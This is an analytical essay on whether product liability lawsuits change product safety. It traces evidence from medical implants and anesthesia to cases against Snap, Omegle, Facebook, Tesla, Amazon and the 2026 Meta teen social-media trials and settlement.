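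In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), a draft of a study published in a journal in 2022, Galasso and Luo measured the damage to innovation by counting patents. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had their own problems, and compared the remaining implants with other medical devices. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to patenting of the other devices. American companies' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign companies, which could buy from suppliers outside the United States. Congress exempted the suppliers from most liability in 1998, and patenting recovered gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they don't subtract the injuries those devices might have caused.

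They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, and the comparison is fair. A lab that supplies its model to thousands of startups resembles DuPont because it has the money that its customers lack. But DuPont could stop supplying implant makers and lose little, while an AI lab that stopped selling access to its models would give up much of its business. The lab seems more likely to raise prices or restrict risky uses than to stop selling access.

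Lawsuits against the device makers themselves produced a more encouraging result. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracked 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a mass lawsuit over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to submit a new device of that type to the Food and Drug Administration. The lawsuits lasted seven years on average. Competitors selling the same type of device also submitted fewer new ones, though the drop was smaller. The companies' other products did not suffer, and applications picked up again once the litigation ended.

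The devices that did appear during and after the lawsuits seem to have been safer. They generated fewer reports of injury and death, and these made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Companies also filed more safety-related patents while the lawsuits were going on. This is probably the best statistical evidence that suing a manufacturer leads to a safer product. Its serious weakness is that Galasso and Luo could count injuries but not how many patients used each device. If doctors used the new devices less, or avoided using them on their sickest patients, injuries would fall without any improvement in design. The patent data don't have this problem, but they are only indirect evidence that patients were safer.

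Seven years is also a long wait for a better device, and patients who need one in the meantime get the old version. Part of the delay may come from the lawsuits themselves, since lawyers warn companies that a jury may take a redesign as an admission that the old version was defective.

For about 20 years, the FDA let manufacturers file some problem reports in a database that the public couldn't see. The same research found that companies whose problems were hidden there faced fewer lawsuits than companies with similar numbers of problems in the public database. Lawsuits evidently depend on someone outside the courts to publish the information that starts a case.

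*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that liability reduced American manufacturers' research spending only where its costs were very high. At the sample average, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent. The data are a snapshot of large companies in the 1980s, so the link could run partly the other way, with inventive companies selling riskier products and paying more for insurance. More research spending also doesn't necessarily make products safer. Still, the pattern fits the implant case quite well, because DuPont's legal risk was enormous relative to what it earned from implants.

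### Anesthesia and the insurers' files

People who defend lawsuits often cite anesthesia as a success. The claims were for malpractice by doctors rather than for defective products, but the doctors responded largely by changing their equipment. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were about 3 percent of insured doctors but accounted for more than a tenth of malpractice insurers' payouts. Their premiums were high and rising. In 1982 a national television program reported that anesthesia accidents were killing or brain-damaging thousands of Americans a year.

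Harvard's teaching hospitals shared an insurer, and a committee of their anesthesiologists reviewed its accident records. In many of the worst cases, the patient had stopped getting oxygen, often because a tube had come loose or gone into the wrong place, and nobody had noticed in time. In 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards that required an anesthesiologist to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in 1986 and later added the pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that measures oxygen in the blood.

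The society also began a much larger study of closed claims, which are malpractice claims that insurers have resolved. Anesthesiologists visited insurers' offices around the country and read the files, which held medical records, expert opinions and sworn testimony that no hospital would have published. In 1989 the reviewers reported on 1,097 cases and judged that better monitoring could have prevented almost a third of the injuries. Some insurers offered lower premiums to doctors who used the new monitors, as the theory of liability insurance predicts. By the 2000s anesthesiologists paid less for insurance, after inflation, than they had in the mid-1980s.

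Anesthesia became much safer, but the evidence that the standards were responsible is weaker than the story suggests. At the Harvard hospitals, healthy patients suffered ten major anesthesia accidents in about 757,000 operations before the standards and one accident in about 244,000 operations afterward. The old rate would have produced about three accidents in the second period, so luck could explain the difference. A Danish-led trial of more than 20,000 patients, published in 1993, found that pulse oximeters caught many more episodes of low oxygen but did not measurably reduce deaths or complications. Deaths from anesthesia were already so rare that even a trial of that size could easily have missed a benefit. Drugs and training were also improving, and may account for some of the gain in safety.

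Even so, the case shows that claims can also provide information about how to improve safety, a benefit that the economic theory mostly leaves out. The premiums gave anesthesiologists a reason to act, and they learned what to do from the files. Eads and Reuter's manufacturers said they lacked that kind of guidance. Anesthesiologists had it because insurers held records from many hospitals and let the profession read them. A patient's lawyer would have seen only one case, and a confidential settlement would have hidden it from everyone else.

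### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that product liability isn't worth its cost for many products. Companies already have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators ban them, so liability's safety benefit is only what it adds to these pressures. For several widely sold products, including cars and small aircraft, they found little evidence that it adds much. They also argue that the need to compensate victims doesn't justify the system, since many victims have health or disability insurance anyway, and getting a dollar to a victim takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average.

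The real cost of lawsuits is the legal expenses, because compensation only moves money from the company to the victim. If victims of a product collect $10 million a year and the lawyers cost another $12 million, the threat of lawsuits has to prevent at least $12 million of harm that customers and regulators would not have prevented, or produce some other benefit that makes up the difference. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much harm lawsuits prevent, which nobody has measured well.

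Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that Polinsky and Shavell come nowhere near proving their case. They're right about the evidence. The main aircraft study couldn't observe design changes, and Garber and Adams studied how markets react to verdicts, not how engineers react to the risk of one. Failing to find an effect with these methods is weak evidence that none exists. Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that a lawsuit lets an injured person hold the company that wronged her to account, which an insurance payment can't do. That may well be true, but it is a reason to have lawsuits whether or not they improve safety.

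The two sides are partly talking about different products. Polinsky and Shavell's argument suits modern cars quite well. Regulators set safety standards and publish crash-test results that buyers can look up, and manufacturers expect to sell to the same families again. The argument also suits small aircraft, since pilots know a lot about the risks and bear them personally. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, published by the Cato Institute, the economist W. Kip Viscusi argues similarly and wants liability to play a selective role.

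The argument is weak for the Pinto that Lilly Gray was driving. In 1972 no federal rear-impact standard covered its fuel tank, and ordinary buyers wouldn't have checked where the tank was. By 1977 there was a standard, so the case for relying on regulators was much stronger for the same model. The anesthesia patients of the early 1980s were in a worse position than the early Pinto's buyers, because they couldn't judge the equipment and were unconscious while it was in use. An AI agent looks more like the 1972 Pinto when only its provider has seen the test results and no regulator has checked them.

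In American law, a patient's ability to sue over a medical device depends partly on how the FDA reviewed it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrides, or "preempts", most state product claims against devices that have passed the FDA's full review. Patients can still sue over devices that reached the market through a quicker process, which requires showing substantial equivalence to an existing device. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over fully reviewed devices dropped after the ruling. Limiting these lawsuits makes sense if the full review catches most design flaws. But when it misses one, an injured patient may have no claim over the design, so a lawsuit that might have exposed the flaw is never filed.

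## What have lawsuits changed in consumer technology?

In six well-known disputes over consumer technology, only the suit against Omegle, a chat site, clearly caused the main change that followed it. When plaintiffs sue a technology company over a feature, regulators, journalists and safety campaigners are usually pressing the company to change it too, so the lawsuit's own effect is hard to isolate. The dates of changes are clearer for apps than for cars, because a software company can change its product on every customer's phone overnight.

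### Snapchat's speed filter

On May 28, 2017, three young men in Wisconsin drove off the road at about 113 miles an hour, hit a tree and died. Minutes earlier, one of them had opened Snapchat, a photo and video sharing app, and used its speed filter, which displayed the user's speed on a picture. In May 2019, the parents of two of them sued the app's maker, Snap, for negligent design. Snapchat gave users trophies without explaining how to earn them, and the parents alleged that many users suspected a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would win one. They argued that Snap should have known this from news stories, an online petition, at least three earlier crashes and at least one earlier lawsuit.

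The trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. In May 2021 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, revived it in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Judge Kim Wardlaw explained that the parents' claim didn't treat Snap as a publisher and didn't depend on anything a user had posted, because Snap had built the filter and the trophies itself. Anyone who makes a product has a duty to design it with reasonable care, and that duty is separate from a publisher's job of choosing which posts to show. Snap could have met it without changing any user's posts, for example by switching the filter off at driving speeds.

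Almost any injury linked to a social network involves something a user posted, so companies could invoke Section 230 against a very wide range of claims. After *Lemmon*, plaintiffs in California and eight other western states could avoid this defense if they showed that a feature was dangerous regardless of what people posted with it. Lawyers later used the same argument against Meta and YouTube over addictive design.

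The court limited this argument. The parents could say that the filter tempted their sons to speed, but not that other users' speeding videos did, because that would blame Snap for publishing those videos. Eric Goldman, a law professor who generally defends Section 230, thought this limit would defeat most design claims and predicted that the parents would probably lose anyway (*The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, 2021). They got further than he expected. His later post, *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?*, reports that in March 2022 the trial judge found it plausible that the filter had caused the crash. Snap had argued that people could use the filter safely on trains and Ferris wheels, which the judge called "highly implausible".

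By then Snap had removed the filter. It began doing so in June 2021, about six weeks after the appeal ruling, and said hardly anyone used it. NPR's *Snapchat Ends 'Speed Filter' That Critics Say Encouraged Reckless Driving* reports that NPR had spent several weeks asking Snap why it kept the filter, and that safety groups had long wanted it removed. So the press may have influenced the timing as much as the court did.

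Before removing the filter, Snap had also made it less dangerous by adding a "Don't Snap and drive" warning, making the feature less prominent and stopping users from sharing driving speeds above 35 miles an hour. If the cap worked, drivers already had no reason to reach 100 miles an hour for the filter, and removing it did little more for safety. The lawsuits, which Snap had faced since 2016, may have contributed to the cap, but so may the publicity about the crashes. The filter was easy to give up because it brought Snap legal bills and bad press and, by the company's own account, was hardly used. Snap would have found it harder to remove a feature that kept millions of people in the app every day.

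Snap removed its speed filter before any jury had heard a case about it. Goldman (2022) pointed out in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software* that a similar Georgia suit, filed in April 2016, was still at the motion to dismiss stage six years later. Bloomberg Law's *Snap Must Face Lawsuit Blaming Speed Filter for Crash Injuries* (2023) reported that a Georgia appeals court let the suit proceed in January 2023, when the Wisconsin parents' case was also still pending.

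### Grindr and Omegle

Before *Lemmon*, the design argument had failed in a case against the gay dating app Grindr. In 2016 a man began impersonating his former boyfriend, Matthew Herrick, on the app. He sent more than a thousand strangers to Herrick's home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick sued in January 2017, arguing that Grindr was defective because it lacked ordinary safety features for detecting and blocking abusive accounts.

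A federal judge in New York dismissed the design claims in 2018, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. Both courts reasoned that the missing features mattered only because they might have stopped the fake profiles, which the ex-boyfriend had written. The case never reached discovery, so the public didn't learn what Grindr knew about such abuse or how much it would have cost to prevent. Nobody has traced a change in the app to the suit.

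C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, the firm that represented Herrick, later sued Omegle, a site that paired anonymous strangers for text or video chats under the slogan "Talk to Strangers!" In 2014 it paired an 11-year-old girl, known in court as A.M., with a man in his late thirties. Over the next three years he forced her to send him sexual images and to recruit other girls. Omegle told children under 18 that they needed a parent's permission, but it didn't check anyone's age. A.M. filed her complaint on November 19, 2021, according to Justia's docket for *A.M v. Omegle.com LLC* (2021). She asked for $22 million.

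In *A.M. v. Omegle.com, LLC* (2022), Judge Michael Mosman refused to dismiss A.M.'s claims over the site's design and warnings. Omegle could have stopped pairing children with adults without reading their conversations. It also paired them before either had typed anything, whereas in *Herrick v. Grindr*, Herrick's ex-boyfriend had to write a fake profile before any stranger could turn up.

This distinction is not always clear. A week before Mosman's ruling, a federal judge in Texas had rejected a claim that Snapchat's design helped a teacher groom a student by making it easy to lie about one's age. Bloomberg Government's *Tech's Online Content Shield Dented by Product Liability Claims* describes the two sets of allegations as similar. Both plaintiffs complained that a service let adults reach children, and a lawyer advising a third company could not have said with confidence which decision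 to follow.

Omegle settled with A.M., the court closed the case on November 2, 2023, and the site shut down six days later. A.M.'s lawyer said the closure was a condition of the settlement (Jurecic and Pompilio, *What the Omegle Shutdown Means for Section 230*, 2023). The founder, Leif K-Brooks, told users he could no longer bear the expense and stress. He had described himself in court papers as the site's only employee (NPR, *Video chat site Omegle shuts down after 14 years*, 2023).

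K-Brooks faced other pressures. The BBC had linked Omegle to more than 50 criminal cases against pedophiles, another family's lawsuit was on appeal, and A.M. was suing under a federal sex-trafficking law as well as over Omegle's design. But because the settlement required Omegle to close, other explanations matter much less than they do for Snap.

ABA Journal's *Tween's parents can't sue video chat service* reported that the other family eventually lost. Omegle filed for bankruptcy in December 2023. A richer company might have kept fighting A.M.'s lawsuit too. Grindr fought its case and won without redesigning anything, while Omegle, which was run by one man, shut down. How much a company changes may therefore depend on how much money it has as well as on how dangerous its product is.

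Closing a site to make people safer also ends its harmless uses. Before it closed, Omegle got about 70 million visits a month, and some former users said they had met their spouses there. Jurecic and Pompilio don't think Omegle was much of a loss, but they worry that fear of similar suits could push sites that are more responsible to take down harmless speech.

### Facebook's face recognition

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature scanned the photos people uploaded, built a digital template of each face and suggested whom to tag. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get people's consent before collecting such data, and users there sued in 2015. They hadn't been injured or lost any money, but the courts rejected Facebook's argument that breaking a privacy law was not in itself a real harm. The statute sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000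 for each reckless or intentional one. A class action combined millions of these claims, so the case didn't depend on individuals being willing to sue over small sums.

The judge had an unusually large say in what Facebook changed. He rejected the first settlement partly because its terms didn't seem to require meaningful changes, according to the final approval order in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021). Facebook then raised its offer by $100 million to $650 million, which was less than three days' revenue. It also agreed to turn face recognition off for anyone who hadn't opted in, and to delete the face templates of Illinois class members unless they consented. A Facebook product manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide. About 22 percent of class members filed claims, compared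 with 4 to 9 percent in a typical consumer case, and each claimant was due at least $345.

In November 2021, nine months after the judge approved the settlement, Facebook, newly renamed Meta, shut down its entire face-recognition system and said it would delete more than a billion templates. Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, gave the company's reasons as growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. Facebook could have kept scanning the faces of people who consented, so the settlement didn't require a shutdown. More than a third of its daily users, about 640 million people, had consented, according to O'Brien and Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data*.

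Facebook faced several other pressures before it shut down its face recognition system. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission had fined the company $5 billion, partly over face recognition, and required it to give people clear notice before using the technology on them. Several states and about two dozen cities had restricted government use of the technology. Weeks before the shutdown, a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, had leaked internal documents that set off perhaps the worst publicity crisis in the company's history.

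Even the new default is hard to credit entirely to the lawsuit. Facebook had already begun asking users in September 2019 whether they wanted face recognition. That was less than a month after an appeals court let the class action go ahead, and about six weeks after the commission announced its fine. The settlement turned a policy that Facebook could have reversed into a promise to a court. The lawsuit probably contributed to the shutdown too, because Facebook risked another claim under the same statute each time it created a template without proper consent. Nobody outside the company can say how much it contributed.

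Meta remained interested in face recognition. In June 2026 the magazine WIRED found code for it in the app for Meta's smart glasses, which was on 50 million phones. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta removed the code a day later. By September plaintiffs were suing Meta again. *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of extracting face data from Facebook and Instagram photos to develop a face recognition system. Although WIRED got a change in one day and the Illinois users had waited more than five years for theirs, a magazine can't order a company to keep its code deleted.

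### Tesla's Autopilot

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

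Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had been overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, and that its design was defective because it let drivers use it on roads it wasn't built for and did too little to keep their attention. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

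The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would be about $128 million and Tesla would still owe roughly $170 million in all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

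The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to install features that aren't standard in the industry. The objection is weaker because General Motors already knew how to do better. Since 2017 it had been selling a rival system, Super Cruise, which used a camera to check that drivers were watching the road and worked only on highways the company had mapped. If courts excused every carmaker that matched common practice, the first company to build something safer would put no legal pressure on the others.

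The biggest change to Autopilot with a known date came from the federal safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes with parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, 20 months before the verdict in the Benavides suit, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more alerts and checks on the driver's attention. The suit dates from 2021 and may have added a little pressure, but the investigation is enough to explain the recall.

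In April 2024 the regulator began investigating whether the recall's update had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. A jury award of $243 million gives Tesla a reason to do more than the regulator demands, and dozens of similar cases are still in the courts. But there is little sign so far that the verdict has prompted a redesign. Tesla stopped using the Autopilot name in its California marketing in early 2026, but it did so after the state's motor vehicle department had threatened to suspend its sales.

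### Defective goods on Amazon

Amazon sells some goods itself and lets outside companies sell many more through its website. When an outside company's product injures somebody, that company may be a small one abroad that never answers the lawsuit. The injured person then wants to sue Amazon, which can pay. Amazon has argued for years that it isn't the seller of these products and so can't be strictly liable.

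Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery on Amazon in 2016, and it exploded and burned her badly. The listing named the seller as E-Life, a fictitious name for a Hong Kong company. Bolger sued in 2017. The trial judge sided with Amazon, but a California appeals court reversed the ruling in August 2020. Amazon had stored the battery in its warehouse, taken Bolger's payment, shipped the battery in an Amazon box and controlled her dealings with the seller. The court reasoned that Amazon was a direct link in the chain between manufacturer and customer and was well placed to press sellers for safer goods.

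The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite result in June 2021, in a case about a toddler who had swallowed the battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, too, but had never owned it. The court ruled that Amazon was therefore not a seller under the state's product liability law, which requires a seller to give up title to the product. Ohio's supreme court had also ruled for Amazon in October 2020, after caffeine powder killed an 18-year-old, but in that case the outside company, not Amazon, had shipped the powder.

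In August 2021 Amazon announced that it would pay customers' claims of up to $1,000 when a marketplace product injured them or damaged their property, whoever had sold it. The company said that claims below this limit made up more than 80 percent of cases. It also told sellers with more than $10,000 in monthly sales to carry liability insurance. Bolger's victory may not be the only reason for the policy, since Amazon also applied it in states where it had won. Four weeks earlier, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator, had sued Amazon over hazardous goods on the marketplace, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. California legislators had also been considering bills to make online marketplaces liable.

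Paying a customer $1,000 after a battery explodes could make later batteries safer only indirectly, by giving the company that pays a reason to find out who sells them. Insurers have the same reason to ask sellers about their products. No good public evidence shows whether either change has reduced injuries. Amazon probably also wanted to settle small claims cheaply and keep its customers.

### How much did the lawsuits change?

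These cases overstate what an average lawsuit achieves, since people mostly remember suits that were followed by some change. If 100 suits over dangerous apps led to five redesigns, a study of only those five would make suing look like a reliable way to fix an app. Herrick's suit is the only one of the six known mainly for failing, and it probably resembles many cases that nobody writes about. The cases also understate the effect of liability, because they leave out the harm it prevented. If a company's lawyers talk it out of launching a speed filter, there are no crashes or lawsuits to study, so researchers can't count the decision as a success for liability.

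The grades below depend mainly on whether the change came after the legal pressure, whether a court or settlement required it, and how well other causes explain it.

| Case | Complaint | Outcome | Product change | Evidence that the suit caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A.M. v. Omegle* | November 2021 | Settled, November 2023 | Site closed, November 2023 | Strong |
| Facebook face recognition | 2015 | $650 million settlement approved, February 2021 | Off by default under the settlement; whole system shut down, November 2021 | Fairly strong for the default, weak to moderate for the shutdown |
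| *Lemmon v. Snap* | May 2019 | Appeal ruling for the parents, May 2021 | Speed filter removed from June 2021 | Moderate |
| *Bolger v. Amazon* | 2017 | Appeal ruling for Bolger, August 2020 | Payments for small claims, announced August 2021 | Moderate for the payments, none for safer goods |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | 2021 | Verdict, August 2025; appeal pending | Autopilot recall, December 2023 | Very weak |
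| *Herrick v. Grindr* | January 2017 | Dismissed, 2018; upheld, 2019 | None traced to the suit | None |

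## What did the social media addiction trials change?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lost two jury trials in March 2026. In August, it agreed to a court order that limits how long teenagers in most of the United States can use its apps. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the main limits, so it's too early to know whether they help.

Thousands of young people, school districts and governments have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube, alleging that the companies designed their apps to keep children hooked. Many of the claims are about features such as autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed that never runs out). *Lemmon* and similar rulings let plaintiffs sue over a company's own design, but not over what users post.

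### Two verdicts in March

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child, was the first plaintiff to take such a claim to a verdict. Her case was a bellwether for more than 3,000 lawsuits in California's state courts. On March 25 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July.

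Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, or about $6 million every 16 minutes. The verdict mattered because many other plaintiffs had cases pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, as K.G.M. did, the companies would owe $18 billion. The actual total will be lower because some plaintiffs have weaker evidence and others will lose, but the companies could no longer assume that juries would reject the theory behind the lawsuits.

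A jury in Santa Fe had found against Meta the day before. New Mexico had sued in December 2023, alleging that Meta's design choices and deceptive statements exposed children to sexual exploitation and other harms. The jury counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on the state's public nuisance claim. He ruled for New Mexico on August 6, comparing Meta's platforms to factories and children's psychological harm to pollution. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) reports that he ordered the company to put $567 million into a five-year fund to repair the damage. Of that, $420 million will pay for young people's treatment, according to Ortutay and Yu (2026), and the rest will go mainly to awareness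 and prevention. The fund and the penalties together make up the $942 million the state reports winning.

Biedscheid also ordered changes to the apps. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) lists a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots and mandatory warnings. The limit works out to about three hours a day, which would still allow heavy use. He refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that the law allows this kind of order only for harms that are still happening or highly probable. The changes apply only in New Mexico, Meta has no deadline for making them, and it has said it will appeal.

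### The settlement with the states

On August 18 another trial opened in federal court in Oakland. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of illegally collecting data from children. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were also the first of the 29 to try claims that it had broken their consumer protection laws. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the eight jurors would only advise Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the final decision. The trial was expected to run into October, but Meta settled on August 26, the day after the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, began testifying. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was still due to appear.

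The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate agreement with similar limits, so New Mexico and Florida are the only states in neither agreement. The judge entered the settlement as a consent judgment on the day it was announced, although the California Attorney General's announcement called it "subject to court approval" and some reports still describe it that way. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* cites the docket entry, which also records that the case is closed. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

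PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) goes through the agreement clause by clause. Its main deadlines are:

| What Meta must do | By when |
|---|---|
| Make the first payment to the states | September 26, 2026 |
| Choose an independent auditor jointly with the states | Late October 2026 |
| Interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and offer them a chronological feed of accounts they follow | Late December 2026 |
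| Cut teenagers off after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m., and hide like counts from them | Late February 2027 |
| Check users' ages to a required standard of accuracy | August 2027 |

The two-hour limit covers Instagram and Facebook together. Meta must try to identify accounts that belong to the same person and count them as one, so opening a second account shouldn't give a teenager more time. Messaging is exempt from both the daily limit and the overnight block. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two hours either, which gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers toward longer videos. A supervising parent can relax the daily limit or turn like counts back on, but a teenager can't do so alone.

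Age checks matter because a 15-year-old who passes for 18 gets none of these protections. If Meta uses a commercially available method, it may mistake no more than 3 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. The targets are looser for methods Meta builds itself. Anyone whose age Meta hasn't assessed within 14 days of opening an account gets the teenage version.

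The auditor can see Meta's internal documents and raw data, and Meta pays for the audits. If the auditor finds a serious gap, Meta has 30 days to write a plan for closing it, which the auditor must approve. Other recommendations aren't binding. The states must keep the full reports confidential, but the auditor will publish a summary of each. The court can enforce the terms, as with any consent judgment. The states accepted a weaker arrangement for misleading statements about safety features. The auditor won't check these statements, and the states can act on one only if a majority of a six-member committee of attorneys general agrees.

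The states put the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12.1 billion is guaranteed. The guaranteed part includes $459 million to settle separate complaints about Facebook sharing users' data. Meta's total of $18 billion apparently includes the Texas deal.

Meta owes the other $5 billion, about 30 percent of the yearly payments, only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap all come under equivalent limits and the richest of them also take on comparable payments. If the rivals adopt the limits, each Meta app would also have a one-hour daily limit within the two-hour total, and the overnight block would lengthen to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. If they don't, Meta's time limits expire after five years.

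This arrangement deals with a weakness of suing one company at a time. A teenager whom Instagram locks out can open TikTok, so Meta loses advertising revenue and the teenager may be no better off. For the states, $5 billion now depends on bringing the other companies in. Meta also wants them to join, even though it would then have to pay more, and on the day of the settlement it published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures.

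### Why Meta agreed

Internal documents were important, though the first ones came to light through the press. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. Nearly every state attorney general then joined an investigation, which the Wisconsin Department of Justice credits with uncovering Meta's internal records of harm to young people's mental health. By the time of the trial, the states could contrast what Meta told parents with what it knew. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the states accused Mosseri of publicly promoting Take a Break, a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app, when very few teenagers used it. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety.

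Settling early kept any further evidence of this kind out of open court. But the timing doesn't prove that Meta settled to hide something, because the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years and parties often settle under the pressure of a trial. James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement partly to child safety bills then before California's legislature.

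Meta also couldn't end the litigation by winning in Oakland. Besides the cases in California's state courts, more than 3,000 lawsuits were pending in the federal multidistrict litigation, and nine other attorneys general had sued in their own states. One school district, Breathitt County, had settled with Meta in May, just before the first school trial. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) reported that about 1,200 districts still had cases pending.

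Meta told the court that penalties in the states' case might reach $1.4 trillion. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that legal experts thought such a sum unlikely, if not impossible. Meta had a reason to quote such a high figure, since an absurd total makes the law behind it look absurd. Still, New Mexico's case had shown how quickly $5,000 penalties add up, even in a state of about two million people.

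New Mexico's $942 million comes to about $440 per resident, while California will receive at most $56 per resident under the settlement. If New Mexico's judgment survives the appeal, the state will have won roughly eight times as much per resident by going to trial. The two cases weren't identical, and the states that settled avoided the risk of an appeal and got deadlines for the product changes, which New Mexico doesn't have. Even so, the comparison suggests that Meta got a fairly good price in the settlement.

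A later case supports that view. In October, a New Mexico judge set Meta's penalty at $25 billion after jurors decided that the company had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta plans to appeal that decision as well. The penalty exceeds the total Meta agreed to pay the other states over ten years.

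### Does the settlement go far enough?

The settlement's most obvious gap is infinite scroll. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the agreement doesn't address it. Autoplay also stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off, and the personalized feed remains the default. Meta can therefore keep the features that plaintiffs blame for compulsive use, as long as it stops teenagers from using them after two hours.

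The daily limit may do more good than removing infinite scroll would, because it caps the time a teenager can spend on Instagram. A teenager who has to tap a button for more posts can still spend five hours there. Defaults also affect people who would never look for a safety setting. Few teenagers chose to use Take a Break, but the new limit applies unless a parent changes it.

Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objects to that reliance on parents and wants companies to make the product safe in the first place. Her criticism is strongest for families in which nobody has time to supervise an account. The strict default still helps those families, but many of the other protections are reports and alerts that no parent will read. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, instead criticizes the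 deal for not changing the data practices behind the harm. EPIC is right that Meta can go on using most of what it learns about teenagers to choose what they see.

Critics also say the sum is small. The guaranteed yearly payments to the states amount to about two days of Meta's revenue, or three if the rivals join. The settlement is larger relative to profit. Meta expected to record a $10 billion expense for it in the third quarter of 2026, nearly two-thirds of the $15.8 billion profit it had made in the second. To judge deterrence, it is better to compare the settlement with what Meta earns by keeping teenagers on its apps for longer, which is far less than its total revenue of $201 billion a year. The time limits directly reduce those earnings and may change Meta's behavior more than the payments do.

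Some of the terms only require Meta to keep measures it had already adopted. Meta introduced special accounts for teenagers in September 2024, 11 months after the states sued, and says several of the agreement's content rules were already in force on Instagram. The court order makes those choices binding, as the Illinois settlement did with Facebook's face-recognition default.

### Settlements before the jury decides

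The states' settlement didn't cover claims by individuals or school districts. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, predicted that it wouldn't stop the flood of other lawsuits against Meta. So far the companies have settled the individual cases one at a time, usually just before trial.

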